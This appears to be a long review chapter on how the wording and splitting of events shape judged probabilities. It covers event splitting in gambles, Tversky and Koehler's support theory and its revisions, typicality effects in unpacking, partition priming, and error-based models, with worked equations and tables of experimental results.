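Gambles I and J both come from a gamble with a 10% chance of $12 and a 90% chance of $96. I improves on it by turning part of the chance of $12 into a chance of $14, and J worsens it by turning part of the chance of $96 into a chance of $90. I therefore dominates J, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more. But I has two poor prizes and one good one, while J has one poor prize and two good ones. In an earlier experiment by Birnbaum and Navarrete, about 70% of 100 undergraduates chose the dominated gamble, in this choice and in three others like it.

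Birnbaum then split the gambles again so that their chances matched line by line. Gamble I became 5% for $12, 5% for $14, 5% for $96 and 85% for $96, and gamble J became 5% for $12, another 5% for $12, 5% for $90 and 85% for $96. Most people now chose I. Confusion alone would move choices towards an even split, so it cannot explain why the majority choice switched from J to I.

Birnbaum's transfer of attention exchange (TAX) model predicted the reversal before anyone tested it. In TAX, a prize's weight depends on its probability and its rank among the prizes. The model values I at 45.8 and J at 63.1 in the original form, and I at 53.1 and J at 51.4 after the second split. Cumulative prospect theory values I at 42.2 and J at 41.9 in both forms. TAX also implies that splitting the worst prize makes a gamble worse, so the effect is not simply a preference for longer lists of prizes.

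How the gambles were displayed made little difference. Birnbaum showed the probabilities as text, pie charts, numbers of tickets in an urn or lists of equally likely prizes, and also varied the labels on the events. In all 12 combinations of format and labelling, most people violated dominance in the original form and respected it after the second split. Showing probabilities as numbers of tickets did not remove the effect, although asking for frequencies had reduced subadditivity in the judgements about causes of death.

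Position in the table did matter in an experiment by Guhling and Römeis, in which 400 people made choices for real money. One split of the column that favoured the safer option raised the share choosing it by about 19.5 percentage points. A second split added only 6 or 7 points, and further splits added little. Moving part of the split event to the far right of the table reduced the effect by about 9 points. Birnbaum's formats did not test this kind of change, so the two results are compatible.

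Guhling and Römeis explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each column's weight combines a part that depends on the column's width and position with an equal share for every column. An event that fills one of two columns gets an equal-share weight of 1/2, which rises to 2/3 when it fills two of three and 3/4 when it fills three of four. This tendency towards equal shares resembles the even split that could explain the car fault tree results.

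So event splitting persisted when participants were paid, and it does not require anyone to forget a possibility or misjudge a probability. Guhling and Römeis cite earlier work, however, in which the effect weakened as people repeated their judgements. Splitting has also distorted tests of other theories. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Salience or event splitting*, controlled for splitting and found no consistent sign that choices depend on how the outcomes of two options are correlated, although they had seemed to in earlier tests. In the Allais paradox, people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They reverse their preference when an 89% chance of nothing replaces the 89% chance of $1 million in both options, which violates expected utility theory. Weber, in *The effects of losses and event splitting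 on the Allais paradox*, found that splitting the outcomes eliminates the paradox.

### Evaluations without any probability

Van Boven and Epley (2003), in *The unpacking effect in evaluative judgments*, studied unpacking in judgements that did not involve probability. In their first experiment, people recommended a harsher punishment for an oil refinery when the description listed the kinds of harm it had caused than when it covered the same harm in general terms. All the listed harms had happened, whereas only one of the possibilities in "homicide by a stranger or by an acquaintance" can be true of a given death.

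A reader may infer from such a list, for instance, that the harm included the most serious illnesses, which would make a harsher punishment reasonable. If the list only makes the harm more vivid, the harsher punishment violates description invariance even though no uncertain event is involved. A new rule for probabilities could not explain that, but if people pay more attention to whatever a description names, that might explain both the punishments and the probability judgements.

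## Support theory: probability attached to descriptions

Support theory expresses as an equation the idea that people give more weight to whatever a description names. When Tversky and Koehler published it in 1994, researchers had long disagreed, as *Support Theory* recounts, about whether the mathematics of chance could represent degrees of belief. Bayesians thought that it could, while sceptics doubted that uncertainty should be given numbers at all. Others, such as Shafer, used numbers but changed the rules for combining them. Tversky and Koehler also used numbers, but attached them to descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Their theory describes how people judge probability, whether or not they judge it well.

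### The support equation

Each description A has a support s(A), a positive number that stands for the strength of the evidence for A as the judge sees it. Suppose that exactly one of A and B is true. The judged probability that A holds rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here A is the focal hypothesis and B is the alternative. Only the ratio of their supports matters, so the unit of support is arbitrary. A judgement of .20 means that the alternative has four times as much support as the focal hypothesis.

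The evidence can be of many kinds. In a passage that Narens quotes, Tversky and Koehler mention objective data, such as the homicide rate, and impressions from rules of thumb. Someone may judge whether Bill is an accountant by how well he fits the stereotype, or the chance of an oil spill by how easily similar accidents come to mind. Support can also come from an argument, for instance that a guilty defendant would not have reported the crime. The theory describes only how the supports combine, not which kind of evidence a person will use.

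Swapping the focal and alternative hypotheses leaves the denominator unchanged, so P(A, B) + P(B, A) = 1. An event and its opposite should therefore receive probabilities that sum to 1, as they nearly did for the attorneys and the medical students. Ding and Feldman asked 603 Americans for the probabilities of five events and of their opposites, with two wordings of each. The average answers summed to about 100% in nine of the ten cases. The exception was a question about whether IBM would be the day's best-performing stock in the Dow Jones index, where the sum was 93.5%. But participants answered the two questions of each pair one after the other, so they could have subtracted their first answer from 100% to get the second.

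With finer divisions, the judged probabilities can sum to more than 1. Consider a student who must major in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and suppose that each major has a support of 10. Someone who judges the probability of economics weighs it against "not economics", a packed description of the other three. Described separately, those three would have a total support of 30, but suppose that the packed description has only 15. The judged probability of economics is then 10 / (10 + 15) = .40. If the same holds for every major, the four answers sum to 1.60. If the packed remainder had the full 30, each answer would be .25 and the sum would be 1.

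The supports need not be equal for this to happen. Let S be the total support of all the outcomes considered separately, and let w be the fraction of the other outcomes' support that survives when a judge packs them together. An outcome with support s has the judged probability

s / (s + w(S − s))

When w is 1, this is s/S, and these shares sum to 1. When w is less than 1, meaning that packing loses some support, the denominator shrinks, the answer rises above s/S, and the total exceeds 1. Koehler and colleagues call w the discounting factor, and in the example it is .5.

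Under support theory, people do not favour a hypothesis just because the question asks about it. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, point out that when a question sets one single outcome against another, the judged probabilities of the two typically sum to 1. Neither side packs several outcomes together, so no support is lost.

### Why a list adds support

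Tversky and Koehler assumed that a packed description never has more support than an unpacked description of the same event. An unpacked description may remind the judge of possibilities or make them more salient. According to Hadjichristidis and colleagues, Rottenstreich and Tversky attributed their own implicit effects to reminders of a hung jury in one case and of crimes of passion in the other.

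Reminders should not affect experts who know all the possibilities, whereas salience could affect anyone. The doctors' answers to the longer list of diagnoses therefore point to salience. But the doctors gave each diagnosis a separate probability, so their answers do not show what effect the longer list would have had alone.

Both explanations assume that people judge a packed description as a whole, without adding up its parts. The students who rated courses against majors for Koehler and colleagues also rated each course against the social sciences in general. French literature scored 3.36 for the social sciences in general, which was close to its score for sociology (3.50), its highest-rated major, and above its average for the four majors (2.80). For three of the four courses, the general rating was closer to the highest rating than to the average, though only slightly so for Western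 civilization. People may have answered the general question by thinking of the major that fitted best.

The same reasoning explains why unpacking the alternative lowers the focal probability. Suppose the question about economics now reads "rather than political science, psychology or sociology", and the list raises the alternative's support from 15 to 24. The judged probability falls from .40 to 10/34, or .29, although the evidence for economics has not changed. Tversky and Koehler's theory would give the same explanation for why naming three more diagnoses halved the doctors' estimate for gastroenteritis.

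### Repacking and the 1997 revision

In the 1994 version, the support of a listed description equals the sum of the supports of its parts:

s(A or B) = s(A) + s(B)

All the lost support is therefore lost in the packed description, and a list should recover it completely. Rottenstreich and Tversky's homicide data contradict this, as becomes clear when the median judgements are converted to support. The question set homicide against accidental death. Give accidental death a support of 60, and assume that the separate parts had the same alternative:

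| Description judged | Stranger or acquaintance: probability | Support | Day or night: probability | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Homicide" | .20 | 15 | .20 | 15 |
| Both parts in one description | .25 | 20 | .20 | 15 |
| Each part separately | .15 and .15 | 10.6 + 10.6 = 21.2 | .10 and .21 | 6.7 + 15.9 = 22.6 |

The 1994 rule nearly holds for killers, where the list has a support of 20 and its parts total 21.2. It fails for times of day, where the list has no more support than plain "homicide", while the parts together have about 50% more.

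The conversion also changes the size of the explicit effects, which were 5 points for killers and 11 for times of day when the probabilities were subtracted. When every part has the same alternative, consistent answers to the separate questions should sum to more than the answer for the whole. If there are 80 deaths, of which 10 are killings by strangers, 10 are killings by acquaintances and 60 are accidents, then strangers account for 10 of the 70 deaths that are either killings by strangers or accidents, which is 14.3%. The figure for acquaintances is the same, so the two sum to 28.6%, whereas homicides are 25% of all 80 deaths. For killers, the separate answers of .15 and .15 imply .26 for the whole, one point above the .25 that people gave the list. For times of day, answers of .10 and .21 imply .27, seven points above the .20 that people gave. So this arithmetic accounts for most of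 the explicit effect for killers, but only a minority of the effect for times of day.

Rottenstreich and Tversky replaced the 1994 rule with two inequalities:

s(H) ≤ s(A or B) ≤ s(A) + s(B)

H is the packed description. The left-hand inequality allows an implicit effect and the right-hand one an explicit effect. The explicit effect is usually explained by repacking. Someone who reads "homicide by day or by night" mentally recombines the two halves, while someone who judges only "homicide at night" has nothing to recombine.

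Rottenstreich and Tversky proposed a second mechanism, anchoring. A judge may start from the probability of one part and raise it too little to account for the other. The homicide data cannot distinguish between the two mechanisms. People gave the day-or-night list a probability of .20, the same as others gave plain "homicide", as repacking predicts. This is also close to the .21 that others gave homicide at night, as anchoring predicts if people barely adjusted.

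The revision fits the data better but rules out fewer results. Under the 1994 rule, a list with less support than its parts combined was evidence against the theory. The revised theory allows the implicit effect, the explicit effect, or both to be zero, and even allows a packed description to have less support than one of its own parts. It therefore allows the attorneys' judgements, in which settlement had a higher median probability than "an outcome other than a judicial verdict".

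### A pull towards equal shares

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, proposed a different reason why wording matters. People who know little about a question tend to give every possibility the same probability, and the wording influences how many possibilities they count. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, yes and no, each with probability 1/2. Asking whether the hottest day next week will be Sunday suggests seven, each with probability 1/7. People's answers lean towards the probability that the wording suggests.

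Neither wording lists more parts than the other, so support theory does not predict which should get the higher probability. It could accommodate any difference by giving the two wordings different support values.

Ding and Feldman repeated four of the studies. Half of their participants saw wordings that suggested two possibilities, and the other half saw wordings that suggested many. The table gives their median answers.

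| Event | Equal share, two possibilities | Median answer | Equal share, many possibilities | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 50% | 24% | 14% | 15% |
| Michigan wins the lacrosse scoring title | 50% | 20% | 14% | 15% |
| IBM rises more than the other 29 stocks | 50% | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 50% | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| An applicant gets one of 10 job offers among 100 candidates | 50% | 70% | 10% | 50% |

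The weekday question rules out the idea that mentioning many possibilities just makes people more cautious, because there it raised the answers. The effect also appeared in the job question, where participants were given an extract from a letter of recommendation. The differences were generally smaller than in the original studies, and the difference for IBM could be due to chance. In the fourth study, people chose between $10 for certain and $50 if IBM rose the most. In Fox and Rottenstreich's version, which used a different stock, 23% took the bet when the wording suggested two possibilities and 11% when it suggested thirty. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24% respectively, so there is little evidence that the effect carries over to choices.

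This matters in decision analysis because the analyst often draws up the list of events that an expert then judges. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that the resulting probabilities lean towards equal shares for the listed events, and suggested that assessors start from equal shares and adjust too little. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports the same effect when people give lower and upper probabilities instead of a single number.

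As with the physicians' four outcomes, a pull towards equal shares can produce the same totals as lost support. Suppose a consistent judge thinks each of the four majors has a probability of .25. If the judge's answer for each major moves 60% of the way from .25 to .50, it becomes .40, and the four answers sum to 1.60, as before.

Other results help to distinguish the two explanations. Listing two kinds of homicide increases the number of possibilities from two to three, which raises the equal share for homicide from 1/2 to 2/3. If 30% of a person's answer came from equal shares, the list would add 5 points, which matches the implicit effect when homicides were split by killer. But it would also add 5 points when they were split into day and night, where the effect was zero. Equal shares could explain this only if readers did not count day and night as separate possibilities, which is much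 the same as saying that they repack them.

Koehler and colleagues asked people to judge the probability that each of five murder suspects was guilty. As Brenner and Koehler recount, the five probabilities summed to more when participants had information that incriminated every suspect more strongly. A pull towards 1/2 does not explain why the total grows with the evidence, although it may well add to the effect. Support theory can explain the growth, but only with an extra assumption about the discounting factor.

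### When two judgements do not sum to 1

The support equation says that judgements of two opposites always sum to exactly 1, and some experiments have found sums above or below it. Narens mentions one extension of support theory that uses a different equation, by Idson, Krantz, Osherson and Bonini (2001). They proposed that people do not treat the focal and alternative hypotheses alike. The judged probability is a weighted average of two comparisons:

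P(A, B) = λ × s(A) / (s(A) + K) + (1 − λ) × s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

In the first comparison, the judge sets the focal hypothesis against a fixed standard K and ignores the alternative. The second comparison is the one in the original equation. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and when it is 0 the formula reduces to the original equation.

The two judgements now sum to more than 1 when the product of the supports is greater than K squared, and to less than 1 when it is smaller. For example, let K be 15 and λ be .4. If both hypotheses have a support of 30, each gets a probability of .57, and the sum is 1.13. If both have a support of 5, each gets .40, and the sum is .80. People would overrate both sides of a question when the evidence for each is strong, and underrate both when it is weak.

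The equation also weakens the effect of unpacking the alternative, because unpacking it does not affect the first comparison. In the example of the majors, raising the alternative's support from 15 to 24 lowered the probability of economics from .40 to .29. Under this equation, with the same K and λ, it would fall only to .34.

Idson and colleagues had people rate the evidence for and against a proposition and judge its probability. The new equation predicted the judgements more accurately than the original. It has two extra constants and includes the original as a special case, so a better fit to the same data is unsurprising. The sums that differ from 1 are stronger evidence for the new equation, because the original can account for them only as error in people's answers.

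### What the theory predicts before anyone measures support

Support is not directly observable. If a researcher infers each support value from the probability it is supposed to explain, the theory can fit a wide range of judgements.

Some of support theory's predictions can be tested without measuring support separately. The judged probabilities of opposites should sum to 1, and judgements should be consistent across comparisons. If a person gives team A a 60% chance of beating B, and B a 60% chance of beating C, the odds are 1.5 to 1 each time. These multiply to 2.25 to 1, so the person should give A a 69% chance of beating C. Ordinary probability has the same rule for questions of the form "A rather than B", so this prediction cannot favour support theory over it. Support theory differs in predicting that judged probabilities total 1 or more when the possibilities are divided into more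 than two, and that unpacking a description never lowers its support.

These predictions give the direction of the effects but not their size. For four outcomes, any total from 1 to just under 4 is compatible with the theory, and Koehler and colleagues acknowledge that its general form predicts only that the total is at least 1. A constant discounting factor would be more precise, but it wrongly implies that doubling the support of every outcome leaves every judgement unchanged, when totals in fact rise if the evidence fits all the outcomes better.

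Koehler and colleagues therefore assumed that the discounting factor falls as the support for the focal hypothesis rises:

w = 1 − β × s(A)

They reasoned that someone with strong evidence for psychology will not bother to think through economics, political science and sociology one by one. In the example of the majors, setting β to .05 again gives a w of .5 and a total of 1.60 when each major has a support of 10. If the support of every major falls to 5, w rises to .75, each answer drops to .31, and the total is 1.23. The relation between w and support cannot be linear everywhere, because at a support of 20 the remainder would have no support and the focal hypothesis would be certain.

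To test this model, Koehler and colleagues needed a measure of support that did not come from the probabilities. In some experiments they had people rate something that support presumably depends on, such as how closely a course is related to a major or how suspicious a murder suspect seems. In another they asked people directly how strongly the evidence supported each hypothesis. They acknowledge that people may not distinguish support from probability when asked directly, and that a rating of suspiciousness is useful only if judgements of guilt depend on it. The linear model fitted well in all five experiments, with both kinds of rating.

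Brenner and Koehler went further and gave each outcome in the packed remainder its own discounting factor. In an election with a popular incumbent and three challengers, for instance, someone judging the incumbent's chances may think only of reasons the incumbent might lose, and so neglect the evidence for each challenger. Someone judging the weakest challenger is more likely to consider the others individually. In four experiments, the factors depended on both the outcome and the remainder it belonged to, and a model with such factors accounted for nearly all the variation in the judgements.

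Brenner and Koehler note that none of these patterns follows from the theory's basic assumptions. They compare their work to finding the shape of the utility function, which relates money to its value for a person, within a theory of choice that does not specify that shape. Precise predictions from support theory therefore require extra assumptions about discounting, which experiments have to establish separately.

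The left-hand inequality, s(H) ≤ s(A or B), expresses most of the theory's claim about implicit effects. Hadjichristidis and colleagues note that Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted an implicit effect three times and observed it twice. The one failure is consistent with the inequality, which allows the two supports to be equal. Only a reliable result in the opposite direction, like the students' answers about asthma and the flu, can refute it.

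## When more detail lowers judged probability

Two of the researchers behind the asthma and flu result kept finding the same pattern, and later worked with Yuval Rottenstreich and Craig Fox, both former co-authors of Tversky, to explain it. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) argues that listing specific cases can raise a judgement, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on which cases the list names.

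### Examples that take the place of others

According to Sloman and colleagues, people who judge a broad category think of its typical members, not every member. For "death from a disease" these might be cancer and heart disease. The description "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" draws attention to the three diseases it names and leaves cancer and heart disease under "any other disease". Participants gave this description a lower probability than "a disease".

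Support theory also assumes that people think of only some members of a category, but it treats the listed examples as additions to whatever the packed description brings to mind. Sloman and colleagues suggest that the listed examples may instead replace the ones people would otherwise have thought of. Total support can then fall if a weak example replaces a strong one, whereas adding examples cannot lower it.

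The effect of a list then depends on how typical its examples are and how much support they have. A typical example changes nothing, because people would have thought of it anyway. An atypical example lowers the judgement if it has less support than the examples it replaces, and raises it if it has more. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai report that Sloman and colleagues confirmed all these predictions. The increase for "homicide by a stranger or by an acquaintance" fits the account if people who read only "homicide" tend to picture a robbery, because killings by acquaintances would then be atypical but well supported.

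Three of the five researchers had already tested the idea in a conference paper. Hadjichristidis and colleagues gave 162 first-year students, at Durham in England and Greensboro in North Carolina, eight short descriptions of people and situations. One was about Sarah, a happy and energetic eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and the students judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets. Each student saw one of five versions:

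| Version | Wording for Sarah | Average judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Packed | "some types of pets" | 56.2% |
| Representative example in the question | "tarantulas or some other types of pets" | 57.3% |
| Unrepresentative example in the question | "horses or some other types of pets" | 44.6% |
| Packed, after a word list with the representative example | "some types of pets" | 55.1% |
| Packed, after a word list with the unrepresentative example | "some types of pets" | 55.0% |

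The averages exclude one of the eight descriptions because students' ratings contradicted the researchers' assumption about which of its examples was representative.

Naming horses lowered the judgement by almost 12 points. Some readers may not count horses as pets, but they should have judged the unpacked description more probable, since for them it covered more possibilities. The word lists tested whether having horses in mind is enough to lower the judgement. Students studied the words for a minute, expecting a memory test, and then answered the packed question. Their judgements hardly differed from those of students who saw no list, so an example seems to lower the judgement only when it is part of the description people are judging.

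Tarantulas are not typical pets, but they are typical of the pets people hate, so the examples in this study differed in how strongly they supported the event as well as in how well they represented the category. The study shows that weakly supported examples can lower a judgement, but it cannot separate the effect of support from that of typicality, which the 2004 account requires.

Its evidence that representative examples have no effect is also weaker than its evidence that unrepresentative ones lower judgements. Each version had only about 32 students. The reported test statistic implies a margin of error of about 7 points on the difference between two versions, so an increase of 5 points, like the one for killers in the homicide data, could easily have gone undetected.

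Students might also have taken "horses or some other types of pets" as a hint that the experimenter meant something unusual by "pets". Hadjichristidis and colleagues tried to prevent this by stating the alternative in every question, here "as opposed to loving all pets". They accept that the examples change how people interpret a category, but see this as part of judging probabilities, not as a misunderstanding of the task.

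### Adding support or averaging it

If "loving all pets" has a support of 10, the support equation gives the packed description a support of 12.8 (from a judgement of 56.2%) and the unpacked description that mentions horses a support of 8.1 (from 44.6%). These figures are rough because the percentages are averages over several descriptions. Under either version of support theory, the unpacked description should have had a support of at least 12.8.

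Hadjichristidis and colleagues propose several small repairs. One is to allow negative support, so that a weak example subtracts from the total. Another is to let the named examples replace others, as in the 2004 account. A third is to average the support of the examples instead of adding it. If horses have a support of 3.3 and the other pets keep their 12.8, the average is 8.1, the value needed to fit the data. Adding them would give 16.1 and a judgement of 62%.

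A 1999 study by Rottenstreich, Brenner and Sood, described by Hadjichristidis and colleagues, offers some evidence for averaging. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken and socially conscious single woman, and found more support for "Linda is a journalist" than for "Linda is a journalist or a realtor", although the second is true whenever the first is. The pattern did not appear when the question was about a randomly selected American. Hadjichristidis and colleagues therefore suggest that people average when they judge by resemblance and add when they judge by frequency.

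This would explain why a list raised judgements of homicide and lowered judgements about Sarah. It doesn't easily explain the result for "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". People presumably judge natural causes by frequency, as they do homicide, yet the list lowered their answers. Replacement explains this result more easily, since asthma and the flu kill fewer people than the diseases that "natural cause" brings to mind.

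### Opposites that sum to less than 1

Superadditive judgements can also occur without a list. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999), in *A Note on Superadditive Probability Judgment*, asked people about subjects they knew little about, such as whether gasoline freezes at a higher temperature than alcohol. If the two freezing points differ, the probability that gasoline's is higher and the probability that alcohol's is higher should sum to 1, but the judgements summed to less. Hadjichristidis and colleagues cite the result as independent evidence that unpacking can lower judgements.

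The support equation rules out such low sums. A plausible explanation is that people who know nothing about gasoline find little reason to think it has a higher freezing point than alcohol, and forget that they have just as little reason to think the opposite. The equation with a fixed standard, which Idson and colleagues proposed two years later, can produce the low sums.

Medians can hide such an effect. If a large share of people answer exactly 50% and most others give lower answers, the mean falls while the median stays the same. Many studies of unpacking, including the lawyers' survey, report only medians, so similar results could have gone unnoticed.

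*Familiarity Bias and Belief Reversal in Relative Likelihood Judgment* reports a related pattern from surveys in which people chose the more likely of two events. They tended to choose the more familiar event, and they also tended to choose it when asked which event was more likely not to happen. The bias was weaker among people who gave each event a probability. Lack of knowledge seems to lower the judged likelihood of both an event and its opposite, but this is not the usual result. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023), which compares a model of judgement with earlier experiments, notes that judgements of two exhaustive possibilities sum to 1 on average.

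Macchi and colleagues compared a certainty with two separate judgements, so the negative effect they found is a total effect. It is not evidence about the implicit effect, but it shows that separately judged parts do not always sum to too much.

### Lists of similar and diverse examples

The typicality account treats each example separately. Experiments by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai, which used similar and diverse lists of European cities, suggest that the mix of examples also matters. In the pilot, the average judged probability across all 12 events was about 55% with diverse examples and 49% with similar ones. In a second experiment, with 131 people, the averages were 54% for diverse examples and 49% for similar ones.

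The researchers then tested whether people had misread the similar lists, for example by taking "Switzerland, Germany, Austria, or some other European country" to mean central Europe. They told 102 people that someone had predicted a holiday in one of the listed countries "or some other European country", and asked whether various facts, such as a trip to Scotland, supported the prediction. People who saw similar examples did read the category more narrowly for 3 of the 12 events, which involved ambiguous categories such as presents for a mother. But in the earlier judgements, the effect of diversity did not differ reliably between these three events and the other nine.

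A lottery question was even harder to misread. People imagined 100 numbered tickets and a person who had bought all those above 50, so the chance of winning was one half. One group judged the chance of winning with "#70, #72, #74 or any other of their lottery tickets". For the other group, the tickets named were 57, 74 and 89. On a scale from 1 to 6, the first group's average was 3.68 and the second's was 3.98. Forgetting a possibility cannot easily explain this difference, since people can see that the person holds half the tickets without recalling individual ones.

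Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai had expected diverse examples to bring more of the category to mind. They tested this on 494 people, who judged an event involving either cars or illnesses and then listed as many other examples as they could in 45 seconds. The judgements of people who had seen diverse examples again differed from the others' by about 5 points. These people listed about as many new examples as the others (5.4 against 5.2), from slightly more subcategories (3.0 against 2.8), but neither measure accounted for the difference in judged probability.

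The cause remains unknown. People may judge a description by how close its examples come to whatever instance they have in mind, and diverse examples are more likely to include a close one. Alternatively, a diverse group may look more like the category as a whole. Neither support theory nor the typicality account predicts the effect, because neither covers how the examples relate to one another.

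### When detail makes an event seem complicated

Listing an event's details may also lower its judged probability by making it feel more complex. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, report six studies in which unpacking often made an event seem less likely, especially when the details were already easy to bring to mind. They argue that people take the complexity as a sign that the event is unlikely. A list can also raise the judgement by reminding people of possibilities, so the result depends on which effect is stronger. When the details are obvious, the list adds complexity without reminding people of anything.

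This is hard to reconcile with the homicide data, where "by day or by night" is a very obvious list and the implicit effect was zero, not negative. But that is only one comparison, and the list added little complexity.

Biswas, Keller and Burman (2012), in *Making probability judgments of future product failures*, found that consumers who imagined reasons why a product might fail judged failure more probable than those who did not. But as they imagined more reasons, the judged probability rose and then fell. Biswas and colleagues attribute this to two conflicting processes. If they are right, a study that compares one list of reasons with no list may find that the list raises or lowers judged probability, depending on its length.

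### Giving each cause its own probability

Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, studied what happens when people are told the probability of an event and then learn how that probability breaks down. In their first experiment, 376 people read that everyone has a 58% chance of a flea bite that causes a new infection. They then read one of three explanations and marked how likely people were to get the infection on an unnumbered slider, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100.

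| Explanation | Average mark |
|---|---|
| One kind of flea causes all the infections | 56.2 |
| Seven kinds of flea cause them, listed by name | 61.1 |
| The same seven kinds, each with its own percentage, summing to 58% | 47.9 |

Names alone raised the mark and percentages lowered it. The first explanation names a flea, so it is not quite a packed description. A later experiment came closer, using a drug that had a 58% chance of causing headaches and worked through either "a class of proteins" or nine named proteins. The average mark was 59.3 for the class, 65.8 for the names, and 53.9 when each protein had its own percentage. The 6.5-point increase from class to names is an implicit unpacking effect, and it occurred although everyone had read the correct probability.

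Karmarkar and Kupor found that describing an additional cause could lower the judged probability of both benefits and harms, even when that cause made the event more probable. People who read that a drug gave 70% of patients a headache through one protein rated a headache more likely than people who also read that a second protein caused headaches in another 0.001%. Karmarkar and Kupor proposed that low percentages prompt thoughts about why the event might not happen, and that people form an overall impression from these thoughts instead of adding the percentages.

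Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, offer a simpler explanation. They reanalysed the data and found that in most of the experiments, the majority of people who saw separate percentages marked the slider near the stated total, while a small minority marked it very low. Some people may have missed the total, and others may have averaged the percentages, which for the fleas gives about 8%. The researchers repeated the flea experiment and asked 200 people to explain their answers. The effect was large among those who did not mention the 58% and absent among those who did.

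They then tried to prevent the errors. In the flea scenario, the effect was 0.70 standard deviations without help, fell to 0.23 when a pie chart accompanied the percentages, and disappeared when people first worked through a similar calculation about car ownership. In other scenarios, the same kinds of help reduced the effect but did not remove it, so errors with numbers are probably not the only cause.

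These studies show that breaking down a probability can mislead people, which matters to writers of health leaflets, but they are weak evidence that unpacking itself lowers judged probability. The percentages give people a sum to work out, unlike a description such as "homicide by a stranger or by an acquaintance". The lists of names without percentages raised the marks in both experiments that included them.

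### Which sign, and when

The explicit effect, the other part of the total effect, is not in serious doubt. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* reports that the sum of separate judgements exceeds the judgement of the list by more as the number of parts grows. In *Medicine in words and numbers* (2007), people assessed several possible diagnoses for each of three medical cases. Their probabilities summed to more than 100% in every case, whether they answered in words or numbers, and the excess was larger when the list of diagnoses was longer. The medical results are total effects, but they agree with the rest of the evidence that judging parts separately inflates the sum.

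Implicit unpacking can raise or lower judged probability. Estimates range from about 12 points below the packed judgement, for weakly supported examples such as horses, to 5 or 6 points above it, for killers and proteins. Most of the evidence for decreases comes from one group of collaborators, but Redden and Frederick, who had a different explanation in mind, also found them. In *Where do hypotheses come from?*, Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman produced both increases and decreases in one experimental design by changing how typical the listed examples were, as their sampling model predicts. This controlled comparison is better evidence that the direction depends on the examples than any count of studies for and against.

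Support theorists have a partial reply. Rottenstreich and Tversky held in 1997 that superadditive judgements are the exception and subadditive ones the rule. This is fair for separate judgements of three or more parts. For a single judgement of a list, whether it holds depends on which lists researchers happen to write, and it does not justify the inequality s(H) ≤ s(A or B), which allows no exceptions beyond chance. Hadjichristidis and colleagues reported that they had consistently failed to find an implicit increase, even with representative examples. They may have been too sceptical, since Karmarkar and Kupor found increases with hundreds of participants, although those people marked a slider instead of stating a probability.

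Rottenstreich himself was among those who concluded in 2004 that support theory could not explain the decreases "in its current formulation". Most of the theory can be kept. Support can still belong to descriptions, the equation can still turn it into probabilities, and the support of a list can still be at most the sum of its parts' supports. But the assumption that unpacking never reduces support has to be dropped, and without it the theory no longer predicts the direction of the implicit effect. A replacement assumption needs the examples' typicality and support to be measured before anyone judges the event, because otherwise it will fit an effect in either direction.

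*From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) still describes the increase from unpacking as robust, despite the evidence against it, and reports that unpacking raised people's estimates of the carbon dioxide emitted by travel. However, an estimate of emissions is not a probability, and adding up sources of emissions makes more sense than adding up a girl's reasons to dislike pets. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) instead treats both increases and decreases as results to explain, including the decrease that occurs when a list names an unlikely part and leaves the rest to a catch-all.

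## Ordinary probability with noise or limited sampling

If each answer were pulled towards 50%, that would explain many of the totals above 100%, including the physicians'. In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) proposed that random errors in memory cause such a pull. On their account, people follow the ordinary rules of probability, and only these errors make their answers inconsistent.

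### Counting with mistakes

To judge the probability of rain, a person in this model recalls past days and counts the rainy ones. The person misreads each memory with a small probability d, taking a rainy day for a dry one or a dry day for a rainy one. If a fraction p of the days were rainy, the person counts 1 − d of them correctly and also counts a fraction d of the dry days by mistake. The average estimate is

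p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

The two kinds of error balance only when p is one half. If it rained on 10 days out of 100 and d is .05, the person on average misses half a rainy day and counts four and a half dry days as rainy, so the average estimate is 14%. In general, the average estimate moves from p towards 50% by a fraction 2d of the distance.

Now divide an event of probability p into n parts that exclude each other, and ask about each part separately. The parts' probabilities add up to p, but every question adds its own d:

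- sum of the parts = (1 − 2d)p + nd
- the whole = (1 − 2d)p + d
- difference = (n − 1)d

With four parts and d = .05, the average estimates for the parts add up to .15 more than the average estimate for the whole. For example, if the whole has a probability of .40 and each part has a probability of .10, people estimate .14 for each part on average, which adds up to .56, and .41 for the whole.

An event and its opposite still sum to exactly 1, because the two added d's make up for the 2d that the pull removes. Support theory builds this rule into its equation, whereas here it follows from the errors. When n outcomes cover every possibility, their estimates sum to 1 + (n − 2)d. We can therefore work out the d that the totals from earlier experiments would require:

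| Judgements | Excess of the parts | In the model | Implied d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search planners, five segments against "inside" | .25 | 4d | .06 |
| Natural causes of death, three parts against the whole | .15 | 2d | .08 |
| Search planners, five exits against "outside" | .53 | 4d | .13 |
| Attorneys, five outcomes of the lawsuit against 1 | .49 | 3d | .16 |
| Options traders, four price ranges against 1 | .50 | 2d | .25 |
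| Physicians, four outcomes against 1 | .64 | 2d | .32 |

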